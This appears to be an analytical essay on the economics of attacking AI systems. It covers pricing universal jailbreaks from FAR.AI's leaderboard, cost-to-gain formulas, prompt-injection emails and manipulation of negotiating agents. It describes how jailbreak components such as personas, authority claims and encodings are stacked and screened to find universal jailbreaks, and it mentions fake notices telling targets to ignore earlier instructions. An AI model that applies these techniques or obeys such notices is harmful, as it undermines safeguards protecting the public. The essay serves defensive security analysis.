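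The cost per success also depends on when the tester stops an unsuccessful run. Runs in the second challenge could last 1,000 steps, and most failures presumably used a large part of them. The successful runs cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stopped when it reached its goal. If every success came within the first $10, an attacker who stopped each run at that point would pay at most $240 per success, a quarter of the published figure. Irregular recommends basing the cutoff on what the relevant attackers can afford.

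### From AI as the tool to AI as the target

In Irregular's tests, an AI model attacks ordinary software. The same cost calculation applies when the target is an AI system, because each jailbreak attempt also has a price and a chance of success, and an attacker can usually try again after a refusal. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) had language models attack AI systems in 70 challenges, usually ten times each, and recorded the API cost. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best attacker, solved 61% of the challenges at least once but succeeded in only 46.9% of its runs.

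Like a success rate, the expected cost can mislead when some goals are much harder than others, because no budget is large enough for a goal on which the attack never works. Prices also fall. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 today and might cost $50 in a year, and suggests repeating tests or publishing token counts so that readers can update the figure. A skilled group with its own software may also pay less per success than the testers did, while a beginner who can't reproduce the testers' setup may pay more.

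A state-backed group that attacks a closely watched system may get only one chance, because a failed attempt alerts the defenders. For that group, the probability of success in the first few attempts matters more than the average cost. Account bans also penalize failed attempts to jailbreak chatbots, though less severely. Suppose an attempt costs ten cents and works 1% of the time, so a success costs $10. If the company bans the account after one failure in ten, and a new account costs $20, the cost per success rises to about $208. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that bans are currently weak because resellers make new accounts easy to get. He would require a minimum deposit for each account.

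If nothing succeeds, there is no cost per success to report. Irregular wants testers to state how much they spent before stopping, since giving up after $2 is very different from giving up after $10,000. A standard rule of thumb turns this spending into a lower bound. After $n$ independent failures, the success probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is at least

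$$\frac{c}{3/n} = \frac{cn}{3}$$

which is a third of the money spent. A fruitless $10,000 therefore supports a bound of about $3,300, and a fruitless $2 supports one of 67 cents. Both bounds apply only to the method that the testers used.

### How FAR.AI built its leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard that gives the cost, in dollars, of attacking the safeguards of leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested four current models and three earlier ones through the companies' APIs.

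They started with 67 jailbreak components, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example by presenting it as the missing part of a document. The rest support it with a persona, a claim of authority, an encoding, or a fixed message that follows the model's first reply. Gleave says that most of the techniques fail on their own but that stacking them works. There are more than 100 million valid combinations.

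A program drew 1,000 of these combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from components that tend to work in practice. All 1,500 attacks are static.

The team tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests ask for technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half are less technical and state a harmful purpose. The specialists disagreed more about the chemical and explosives requests, because a dangerous procedure in those domains may also have industrial uses. But without a jailbreak, the models refused almost every request in both domains, even when the testers sent each one ten times.

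A reply counts as a success only if three automated judges accept it. The first checks that the reply helps, the second that it addresses the attacker's goal, and the third that it contains enough of the harmful details on a list prepared for that request.

Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. Timm and colleagues instead screened the attacks in three rounds, separately for each domain, and dropped weak ones early.

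| Round | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

An attack that passes the last round is a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first round took only 60,000 attempts per model, and it rarely eliminates an effective attack. For example, an attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

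The judges were strict. When Timm and colleagues compared them with human labels on 600 replies, the judges had wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%, just above the 75% bar. In biology the judges missed a third of the successes, so the same jailbreak would score about 67% and fail. The misses can't be quite that even, because ten of the expert's attacks cleared the bar for biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the published number, especially in biology.

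### What random search and the expert found

The table counts an attack once if it is universal in at least one domain. The last column is the money spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average spending per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
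| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues say the expert found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random search. The advantage per attack is larger, because the expert had only 500 attacks, half as many as random search. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in some domain, against 6.3% of the random ones, a 12-fold difference. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 46% and 1.8%, a 26-fold difference. Someone who picked one of the expert's attacks at random would probably get a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, though perhaps not in the domain they wanted.

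Much of this skill lay in leaving out components that didn't help. The expert used a few that each raised the success rate, while the random attacks often included ones that did nothing or made the attack worse. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. Gleave thinks people are still better than automated search at recognizing patterns that will generalize.

The expert and the random search mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Across the two vulnerable models and five domains, their success rates had a correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems to be a good way to find a model's weaknesses, but it greatly understates how easily an expert can exploit them. One person carried out all the expert attacks, so nobody knows how much another expert's results would differ.

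Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly except in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The strict judging may explain part of this, but Gleave explains it more directly by saying that companies worked on biology first and that the line between harmless and dangerous questions is clearer there than in chemistry. Grok's history supports this. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the other four domains stayed about as vulnerable or became more so.

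These counts don't measure whether the models' answers were correct, because the judges checked that replies were specific and relevant but didn't check their accuracy. Gleave mentions a study in which jailbreaking lowered a model's accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, and more recent work at Anthropic that found almost no loss in newer models. If half of the jailbroken answers were wrong, a correct answer would cost twice as much as a compliant one, and the attacker would still have to work out which answers were correct.

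### The cost formula

The $58 and $278 are Irregular's measure applied to jailbreaks. Multiplying them by the number of jailbreaks shows that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on random search against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a real attacker may need only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. The average also treats ten versions of one trick the same as ten different tricks. Timm and colleagues therefore built a model of an attacker who tries candidate attacks in random order and stops at the first one that proves universal. The expected cost is

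$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \left[8 + 95\,\bar{s}\right] \times \frac{N}{W} \times R$$

- $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt, calculated from the tokens it uses and the company's API price.
- The bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. If it passes, the attacker tries it 95 more times. $\bar{s}$ is the average probability of passing.
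- $N/W$ is the expected number of candidates the attacker goes through. $N$ is the number of candidates in the pool, and $W$ is the sum of each candidate's probability of passing both the 8-request screen and the full test. The model discounts weaker candidates, so one that works on exactly 75% of requests adds only about a third of a jailbreak to $W$.
- $R$ is a correction for near-duplicates, and it equals 1 if the working jailbreaks have nothing in common.

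The full test has 103 attempts so that the attacker can distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. With that many attempts, the attacker accepts the weaker jailbreak at most 5% of the time and the stronger one at least 80% of the time.

As an invented example, let an attempt cost two cents, let 5% of candidates pass the screen, let the attacker go through 50 candidates, and let the correction for duplicates be 1.5. The average candidate then takes $8 + 95 \times 0.05 = 12.75$ attempts, and the total is

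$$\$0.02 \times 12.75 \times 50 \times 1.5 \approx \$19$$

The correction would be 1.5 if two equally good jailbreaks shared half of their combined components, for instance if each had three components and they shared two of the four distinct ones. With ten equally good jailbreaks that all overlapped this much, the correction would be 5.5.

It is hard to see why duplicates should raise the attacker's cost in this model. If 10 candidates out of 1,000 work, an attacker who tries them in random order will find one after about 90 tries on average, whether the ten are near-copies or completely different. The correction for duplicates makes more sense from the defender's side, since a company can block ten near-copies with one fix. The modeled cost therefore partly measures how many separate weaknesses the AI system has, and it probably overstates what a random searcher would pay.

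### Two prices that disagree

The table shows the modeled dollar cost of finding one universal jailbreak. The rows without screening are for an attacker who gives every candidate the full 103 attempts.

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screening | 102 | None found | 136 | 164 | 206 |
| Grok 4.5, without screening | 719 | None found | 838 | 925 | 954 |
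| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | 307 | None found | 393 | 316 | 581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without screening | 3,300 | None found | 2,800 | 1,900 | 6,200 |

Screening is a simple precaution that makes a jailbreak about 5 to 11 times cheaper, so anyone quoting a price from this model should say whether the attacker screens.

The modeled costs also rank Grok's domains differently from the average spending. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak found. But cyber's modeled cost is $206, the highest of the four domains with any jailbreaks, probably because random search found many cyber jailbreaks that resembled one another or barely qualified. Timm and colleagues' different cost estimates do agree on which models are stronger, as they point out, but average spending and modeled cost would give a developer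 different answers about which Grok domain to fix first.

The launch post also overstates what $58 buys. It describes an attack that works "across every domain we tested", but $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Random search found no jailbreak that was universal in biology.

The modeled dollar amounts depend heavily on choices about the test. Grok's median cost over the five domains ranges from $120 to $925, depending on how the attacker screens. Distinguishing 75% reliability from 80%, rather than from 85%, would take 441 attempts in the full test, and the cost would rise roughly in proportion. The cost falls when Timm and colleagues demand a more reliable jailbreak, because confirming one then takes fewer attempts. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the dollar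 amounts.

Timm and colleagues similarly caution that their cost figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. For anyone else, the figures show how the models compare but not what an attack would cost. The figures also leave out wages for the expert's time.

### What ">$14.2k" means

Where random search found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues report a cost of more than $14,200. They say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much if one exists. The figure applies to every domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and to biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If no candidate works, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so they use the rule of thumb described above and replace $W$ with 3, the largest value still reasonably compatible with finding nothing.

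The same $14,200 appears for all four models, whether or not the attacker screens candidates, and the formula can't produce this. An attacker who screens would drop almost every failing candidate after 8 attempts instead of 103, so the bound with screening should be up to 13 times lower, or as little as about $1,100. The bound should also differ between models, because the price of an attempt does.

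The problem is clearest in Grok's biology result. The random search made at least 40,000 attempts on Grok 4.5 for about $3,700, or at most nine cents per attempt. Even if FAR.AI had spent it all on biology, finding nothing would support a bound of only about $1,200. Biology was one of five domains, so the real bound is probably a few hundred dollars. With 1,000 candidates and no correction for duplicates, the formula gives $14,200 only if the attacker doesn't screen and pays about 41 cents per attempt. FAR.AI may have calculated one bound for an expensive case and used it everywhere, but this is a guess.

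The wording is also a problem because the bound applies to the average cost, and an individual attacker may spend less. If finding a jailbreak by random search cost exactly $14,200 on average, about 63% of attackers would find one for less.

The models can be compared without the dollar figure. None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the true share is probably below 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.3% for Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks show a much wider gap. If the 500 attacks are a fair sample of what that expert would build, fewer than 0.6% would be universal against the two stronger models, while 46% were against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 77% against Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's headline claim is that the cost of breaking these models varies more than a hundredfold. The dollar bound doesn't establish that, but the expert's results show a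 gap of about that size in how often attacks work.

Attackers who use other methods may spend less than $14,200. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which are often the most effective against well-defended models, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. With static attacks, it found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute developed one for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of work would cost $1,200. Those experts had unusual skill and access, and the two teams may have faced different versions of the safeguards, so $1,200 isn't the right price either. According to the notes to Gleave's interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Three 40-hour weeks at the same rate would cost $24,000.

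### A minimum standard without a price

Timm and colleagues also turned their test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which doesn't depend on the cost formula. It requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds they tested can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. They argue that a company can meet this requirement with defenses its competitors have already published and deployed, such as separate filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Given only one layer of defense, Gleave would monitor the transcript of a model that has to reason before it answers, because even a jailbroken model's reasoning tends to show what it is about to do.

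By this standard Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly fail, and no correction to the formula would change that. Passing is much weaker evidence of security. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of the explosives requests would not count as universal, so a model could have many such weaknesses and still pass. FAR.AI acknowledges in the launch post that it tested only some attacks and that passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

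FAR.AI intends to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, and Gleave has promised a section for open-weight models, which his team has always broken within a few hours. The July prices are already for an older generation of models. By mid-November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had results for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but it reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, not the cost. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt cost ten cents, a made-up figure, a success would cost about $1.75 and $7 respectively. These costs can't be added to FAR.AI's table, because Gray Swan counts a single break as a success, while FAR.AI priced the search for a jailbreak that works on at least three quarters of a domain.

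## Comparing the attacker's cost with the attacker's gain

Whether a $10,000 jailbreak is expensive depends on what an attacker can earn with it. Someone who expects to make $500 will look for an easier crime, while someone who expects to make $1 million will gladly pay. People who want red teams to compare the attacker's cost with the attacker's gain argue in four steps:

1. No system is unbreakable, so perfect security is not a sensible goal.
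2. An attacker who has a choice attacks a system only if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost.
3. A system is therefore fragile to the extent that the gain exceeds the cost.
4. A defender should try to reverse this by raising the cost or reducing the gain until attacks stop paying.

The first step of the argument is well supported for language models. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a mathematical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. But the result shows only that the prompt exists. Finding it might cost more than anyone would pay, so the next step concerns cost.

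The second step applies only to attackers who want money, and some want other things. Even if an attack would earn more than it costs, an attacker who wants money may choose another crime that pays better. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that attackers sometimes have an alternative that doesn't require fooling the model. For example, someone who wants a loan they don't qualify for could forge a payslip instead of studying the bank's scoring model.

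### From security economics to Microsoft's eighth lesson

The argument comes from security economics, a field that took shape around 2001. That year Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, gave a statistical reason to believe the first step. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, apparently because of an arithmetic error, so his case is stronger than he claimed.) The defender does better if one repair removes many bugs, or if the security-critical part of the program is small enough to check completely.

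In his paper, Anderson writes mostly about incentives and doesn't say how much security is enough. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its *cost to break*, which he defined as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it. He suggested that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief.

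Schechter wanted to use a market to measure the cost to break a product. A company offers a reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. The cost to break the product is then at least as high as the reward, since anyone who could find a vulnerability for less would have sold it. To show that a competitor's product is weaker, the company buys one working exploit for it at a price below that reward.

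Anthropic's bug bounty for its constitutional classifiers came close to this design. Nobody won the top prize of $15,000, so by Schechter's reasoning a universal jailbreak cost at least about that much to find. But the participants spent roughly 3,000 hours in total, so the prize comes to only $5 an hour. Many probably took part for reasons other than money, so the hours are better evidence of difficulty than the prize.

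Researchers at Microsoft then applied the argument to crime against ordinary internet users. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that the traditional rule of protecting against every possible attack is inappropriate for criminals who want money, because their gains are finite, their costs are not zero, and they have to make a profit on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of their dog. An attacker who knows the name may get into an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Many attacks that work in a demonstration would lose money for anyone who tried to make a living from them.

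Machine learning researchers applied the same reasoning before chatbots were common. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) defines the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and trains classifiers against attackers who spend more when the potential gain is larger. A fraud detector trained this way should be hardest to fool on the largest payments.

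Microsoft's red team (Bullwinkel and colleagues) applied the argument to generative AI. The last of its eight lessons is that "the work of securing AI systems will never be complete". They say that practical security should aim to make a successful attack cost the attacker more than it is worth, ideally much more. They also say that most models still take little effort to jailbreak, so real attackers rarely use more demanding methods. They hope that better design will make prompt injection much less of a problem, as it did with buffer overflows, a programming flaw that was widespread in the early 2000s.

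### The formula

Suppose an attacker pays a fixed cost $F$ to prepare, for example to find a jailbreak or write a program, and then makes $n$ attempts. Each attempt costs $c$, brings an expected penalty $L$, and succeeds with probability $p$. Each success brings a gain $G$. The expected profit is

$$n(pG - c - L) - F$$

and the cost-to-gain ratio is

$$\frac{F + n(c + L)}{npG}$$

The attack is profitable if the ratio of cost to gain is below 1. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021), a game-theoretic analysis of attacks on classifiers, also separates initial from ongoing costs. In its analysis, an attacker incurs some of the initial costs even without attacking, because investigating a target takes time.

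This example uses invented numbers for the scammer who hides instructions in emails to an AI assistant. Preparing the attack costs $200, and each email costs one cent. One email in 1,000 succeeds, which earns the scammer $50 on average, and nobody is ever punished. The table shows what happens if the assistant's developer then halves the success probability, and if the scammer responds by sending twice as many emails.

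| | Original attack | After the developer's improvement | After the scammer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Success probability | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Total cost | $300 | $300 | $400 |
| Expected gain | $500 | $250 | $500 |
| Cost-to-gain ratio | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected profit | $200 | –$50 | $100 |

The developer's improvement is real, and at 10,000 emails it makes the attack unprofitable. But the scammer only has to send more emails to make a profit again. The break-even number is

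$$n = \frac{F}{pG - c - L} = \frac{200}{0.025 - 0.01} \approx 13{,}300$$

As the number of emails grows, the $200 matters less and the ratio approaches $(c + L)/(pG)$, which is 0.4 here. The defender can stop the attack at every scale only by pushing the expected gain from one email below the cost of one email.

The ratio doesn't show how large the profit is. A criminal would rather spend $1 million at a ratio of 0.9 than $2 at a ratio of 0.5. The cost is also easy to understate. If the $200 doesn't include two days of the scammer's own work, the original attack earns $100 a day, and the scammer may be able to earn more doing something else.

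### Reusable attacks

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that need separate work on each victim. The first kind, which has a small $c$ in the formula, reaches vastly more people. To compete, an attacker who works on one victim at a time has to find victims worth much more than average and be able to recognize them beforehand.

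A universal jailbreak moves an attack from the second kind toward the first. Nearly all of the cost is then $F$, which the attacker pays once, because the attacker no longer has to work around the model's refusals for each request. FAR.AI's dollar estimates for current models are mostly estimates of this fixed cost. If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and a criminal group uses it for 100,000 requests, finding it adds ten cents to the cost of each request.

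Schechter noted in a 2002 footnote that a system that costs $1,000 to break protects $100 only if the thief can't spread that cost over ten or more thefts. A red team that reports the price of a jailbreak should therefore also report how many times an attacker could use it before somebody stopped it.

The formula treats $p$, $c$ and $G$ as constant, but they change over a long campaign. Users learn to recognize a scam, the easiest victims run out, and stolen data gets cheaper when a lot of it is for sale. Fruböse and Hetzel's method for such cases starts from an attack tree, a diagram of the steps that can lead to an attacker's goal. Instead of giving each step a single price, they give it a total cost that depends on how many times the attacker has carried it out, and they let the damage level off as the attack is repeated. Their method needs much more data than the simple formula, which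 is enough to show whether a change will raise or lower the ratio.

### Measuring the gain

Most red teams measure only the attacker's cost. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, instead had attackers try to earn as much as possible from AI agents in four simple economic games. In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 units, and each has a private cost of 30. An agreement therefore leaves a surplus of 40 to share, and if they can't agree, both get zero. An attacker whose profit exceeds 40 has persuaded the other player to accept a loss when it could have refused the deal and got zero.

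Both attacker and target were language models. The attacker, GPT-5.2, started with an ordinary instruction to maximize its own payoff. A program then wrote variations on this instruction, played games with each, kept the four that earned the most, and repeated this for five rounds, producing at most 60 variations. The only feedback was the attacker's surplus, so the test needed no judge.

The table gives average surpluses over 20 games. In the last column, the target had extra instructions it had written after reviewing its worst losses.

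| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Increase | Target after search | Target with extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | 44.50 | –25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | 43.45 | –24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | 36.35 | –17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | 33.25 | –15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | 21.15 | –2.40 | 5.70 |
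| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 18.85 | –13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, the attackers took about half of the 40 units. Afterward they took between 18.85 and 44.50 more, and every target lost money on average.

GPT-5.2 appears to be the strongest target on average because it walked away more often, but it accepted very poor terms when it did agree. For the other five models, the two players' surpluses after the search add up to exactly 40, so the target accepted a deal in every game. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26, which is what 13 agreements in 20 games would produce. In those 13 games the attacker must have taken about 60 units on average, nearly as much as from the weakest models. This mix of outcomes also makes GPT-5.2's average the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25 to 53, although the paper labels this as the interval for the increase.

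A filter that searches for jailbreaks would miss many of the winning tactics. Attackers claimed to be in a hurry, invented technical rules, or said their budget was fixed. Wang and colleagues say the attackers didn't mainly rely on jailbreaks or prompt injection, though several of the examples they published are fake official notices with instructions for the target to ignore its earlier instructions. The extra instructions made every target's average surplus in the bargaining game positive, but this was a static test against the attacker that had produced the original losses. Preliminary tests with attackers that searched again gave good results in most settings, though a minority of cases needed further rounds of repair.

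The experiment measures $G$ but not $F$ or $c$, so it can't show whether these attacks would be profitable. $G$ is also not measured in money. In a hypothetical case where the search cost $50, the extra surplus from GPT-5.2 would repay it after three negotiations if a unit is worth a dollar, or after 266 if a unit is worth a cent. Shopping agents that haggle thousands of times a day could plausibly reach either number, but someone who meets the target only once would not recover the cost.

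Other tests use bug bounties to put a dollar value on the gain. BountyBench, which Andy Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, has AI agents find, exploit and repair flaws in real software, so AI is the tool in these attacks. It values each flaw at the bounty a company paid for it. A bounty is what a company pays an honest researcher to report a flaw, and it can differ greatly from what a criminal would earn or what the victims would lose. Brokers' prices for working attacks are closer to the attacker's gain, because the buyers intend to use or resell the attacks. A personal blog by lucavauda, *Failure got cheap*, reports that one broker, Crowdfense, offers up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone and $3 million for one on the Chrome browser.

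### Cheaper attacks and smaller targets

When attacks get cheaper, targets that were never worth attacking can become profitable. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to criminals' use of language models. They value an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and writing the exploit. This explains why criminals have concentrated on popular software, since a program with 10 million users has 1,000 times as many potential victims as one with 10,000 but isn't 1,000 times harder to attack.

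Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. People checked all 54 flaws the model reported and confirmed 19, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each severe flaw, not counting the human checking.

Carlini and colleagues thought this attack was very unlikely to pay, and a rough calculation supports them. They cite an average bounty of $501 for the same type of flaw at companies with millions of users. If a flaw's value is proportional to the number of users, $501 for a million users means about 50 cents for 1,000. A severe flaw in one of these extensions would then cost 180 times what it was worth.

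Other attacks in the paper were much closer to breaking even. Searching half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords cost $1.50 with a conventional tool and $60 to $100 with a cheap language model, which found about twice as many passwords. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. In another test, a model used $3 worth of tokens to take control of a banking website in a customer's browser and fill in a $500 transfer to an account the testers chose.

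Carlini and colleagues also expect language models to increase the profit from each victim. Ransomware attackers make the same demand of everyone because studying each victim would cost too much. A model can read all of a person's messages and look for whatever they would pay most to keep quiet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this with the Enron emails and correctly identified an employee who was having an affair. Running it on all 150 employees' emails would have cost several thousand dollars. The 2011 example of a dog's name used as a password may stop being safe for the same reason, since a model could search a million people's social media for their pets' names.

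In 2025 Carlini and colleagues considered most of these attacks too expensive to be profitable, and they wrote that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. The second point is already out of date. According to lucavauda, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in April 2026, after about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. At $20 a run, lucavauda argues, the main question is now how many attempts an attacker can afford, rather than which targets are worth attacking. Lucavauda adds that attempts by AI agents aren't independent, because an agent can learn from earlier failures. If so, $p$ rises during a campaign, and the formula with a constant $p$ makes the defender look safer than they are.

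The same change affects attacks on AI systems. Writing a custom prompt injection by hand was hardly worthwhile against an assistant that only one small company used. If an attacker model can study the company's website and write a convincing email for a few cents, the company can no longer rely on its small size for protection.

### What each defense changes

Each defense changes a particular term of the formula, and which term it changes affects how well it holds up when the attacker makes more attempts. The next table starts from the scammer's 20,000 emails, where the ratio is 0.8, and applies one hypothetical defense at a time. The last column gives the value the ratio approaches as the number of emails grows.

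| Defense | Change | Ratio at 20,000 emails | Ratio at very large scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Block known attacks, so that the scammer has to find a new one | $F$ rises from $200 to $1,000 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Filter emails for hidden instructions | $p$ falls from 0.05% to 0.025% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Close sending accounts, which cost $20 to replace, after 1,000 emails on average | $L$ rises from zero to 2 cents | 1.6 | 1.2 |
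| Prosecute, with a low chance of a heavy fine | $L$ rises from zero to 1 cent | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Limit how much a victim can lose | $G$ falls from $50 to $10 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Stop the assistant from showing links to unknown sites | $p$ falls to zero | No gain | No gain |

Raising the fixed cost has a large effect at first, but the effect disappears as the scammer sends more emails. At 100,000 emails the ratio is back to 0.8, even though the scammer paid five times as much to prepare. A developer can prevent this by finding and repairing the weakness quickly, which limits $n$. If the developer in this example had raised no costs but had shut down the attack after 10,000 emails, the scammer would have lost $50. Monitoring and fast repair therefore matter most against universal jailbreaks, which have a high fixed cost and need many uses to recover it.

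Filters mostly lower $p$. Several in a row can lower it quickly, because an attack has to get past every one. If each of two filters stops 90% of attacks and they fail independently, 1% get through both. But filters that look for the same signs won't fail independently, so wording that gets past the first will often get past the second.

Bans and rate limits penalize attackers for failed attempts. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that researchers usually treat a rejected attempt as no worse for the attacker than an accepted one. In real systems for detecting fraud or malicious content, a rejected attempt can trigger rate limits, blocking or human review. Stealthier attacks cut the number of rejected attempts to a few hundred, but that is still plenty to alert a defender. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* adds that the defender may learn something about the attacker's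 methods from every failure, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. None of this applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because they don't need anything the defender can take away.

Limiting an agent's permissions and the attacker's payoff helps even if the model is completely fooled. The bank in Carlini and colleagues' test asks customers to confirm transfers to new recipients by a second method, so the $500 would not have left the account even if the model had filled in the form perfectly. A company can similarly require a person's approval before an agent makes a payment above $20. However, an agent that can't spend money or open links is less useful, and the formula leaves out this loss to the defender.

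Legal penalties are part of $L$. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that regulation can also raise the attacker's cost by making organizations follow strict security practices, which leaves fewer easy targets. The expected cost of a penalty to an individual attacker is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. The one cent per email in the table could represent a $200,000 fine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught over the whole campaign. An attacker in a country that never prosecutes such crimes can treat this cost as zero.

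### The defender's own calculation

A company that is deciding what to buy usually asks how much of its own money a defense would save. Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, calculate this as

$$\text{return on control} = \frac{\text{expected loss without it} - \text{expected loss with it}}{\text{cost of the control}}$$

Researchers built a small question-answering system on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and connected it to a store of made-up names and social security numbers. An automated tool attacked it in five ways, including prompt injection and attempts to extract the personal data. For $s$ successes in $n$ trials, they estimated an attack's probability of success as $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which gives 1.9% for an attack that failed in all 50 trials. They then simulated the losses 10,000 times, using ranges based on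 an IBM report on the cost of data breaches.

| Control | Expected loss | Return on control |
|---|---|---|
| None | $313,712 | |
| Access control, which keeps personal data from unauthorized requests | $18,966 | 9.83 |
| Redaction, which removes names and numbers before the model sees them | $134,425 | 5.97 |
| Guardrails, which check the model's answers against a policy | $312,256 | 0.05 |

The two controls that kept data away from the model did far better than the one that checked its answers. This is consistent with the case for limited permissions, but the exact returns are not very informative. Moulton and colleagues assumed that every control cost $30,000, so the ranking reflects only how much each reduced losses. They simulated access control by making the personal data unavailable, which was bound to stop leaks, and they didn't measure how much less useful the system became. The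 guardrails result comes from one configuration on one very small model.

The units also don't match, because the $30,000 is a yearly cost while the expected loss covers one attack of each kind. The returns are therefore correct only for a company that faces one of each a year. If it faces one of each every ten years, the return on access control falls from 9.83 to 0.98, and the control no longer pays for itself. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* does include the rate of attacks in its model of when a company should invest in a more robust classifier. It concludes that the investment is often a poor one, because the attack is impractical or a simpler precaution would stop it.

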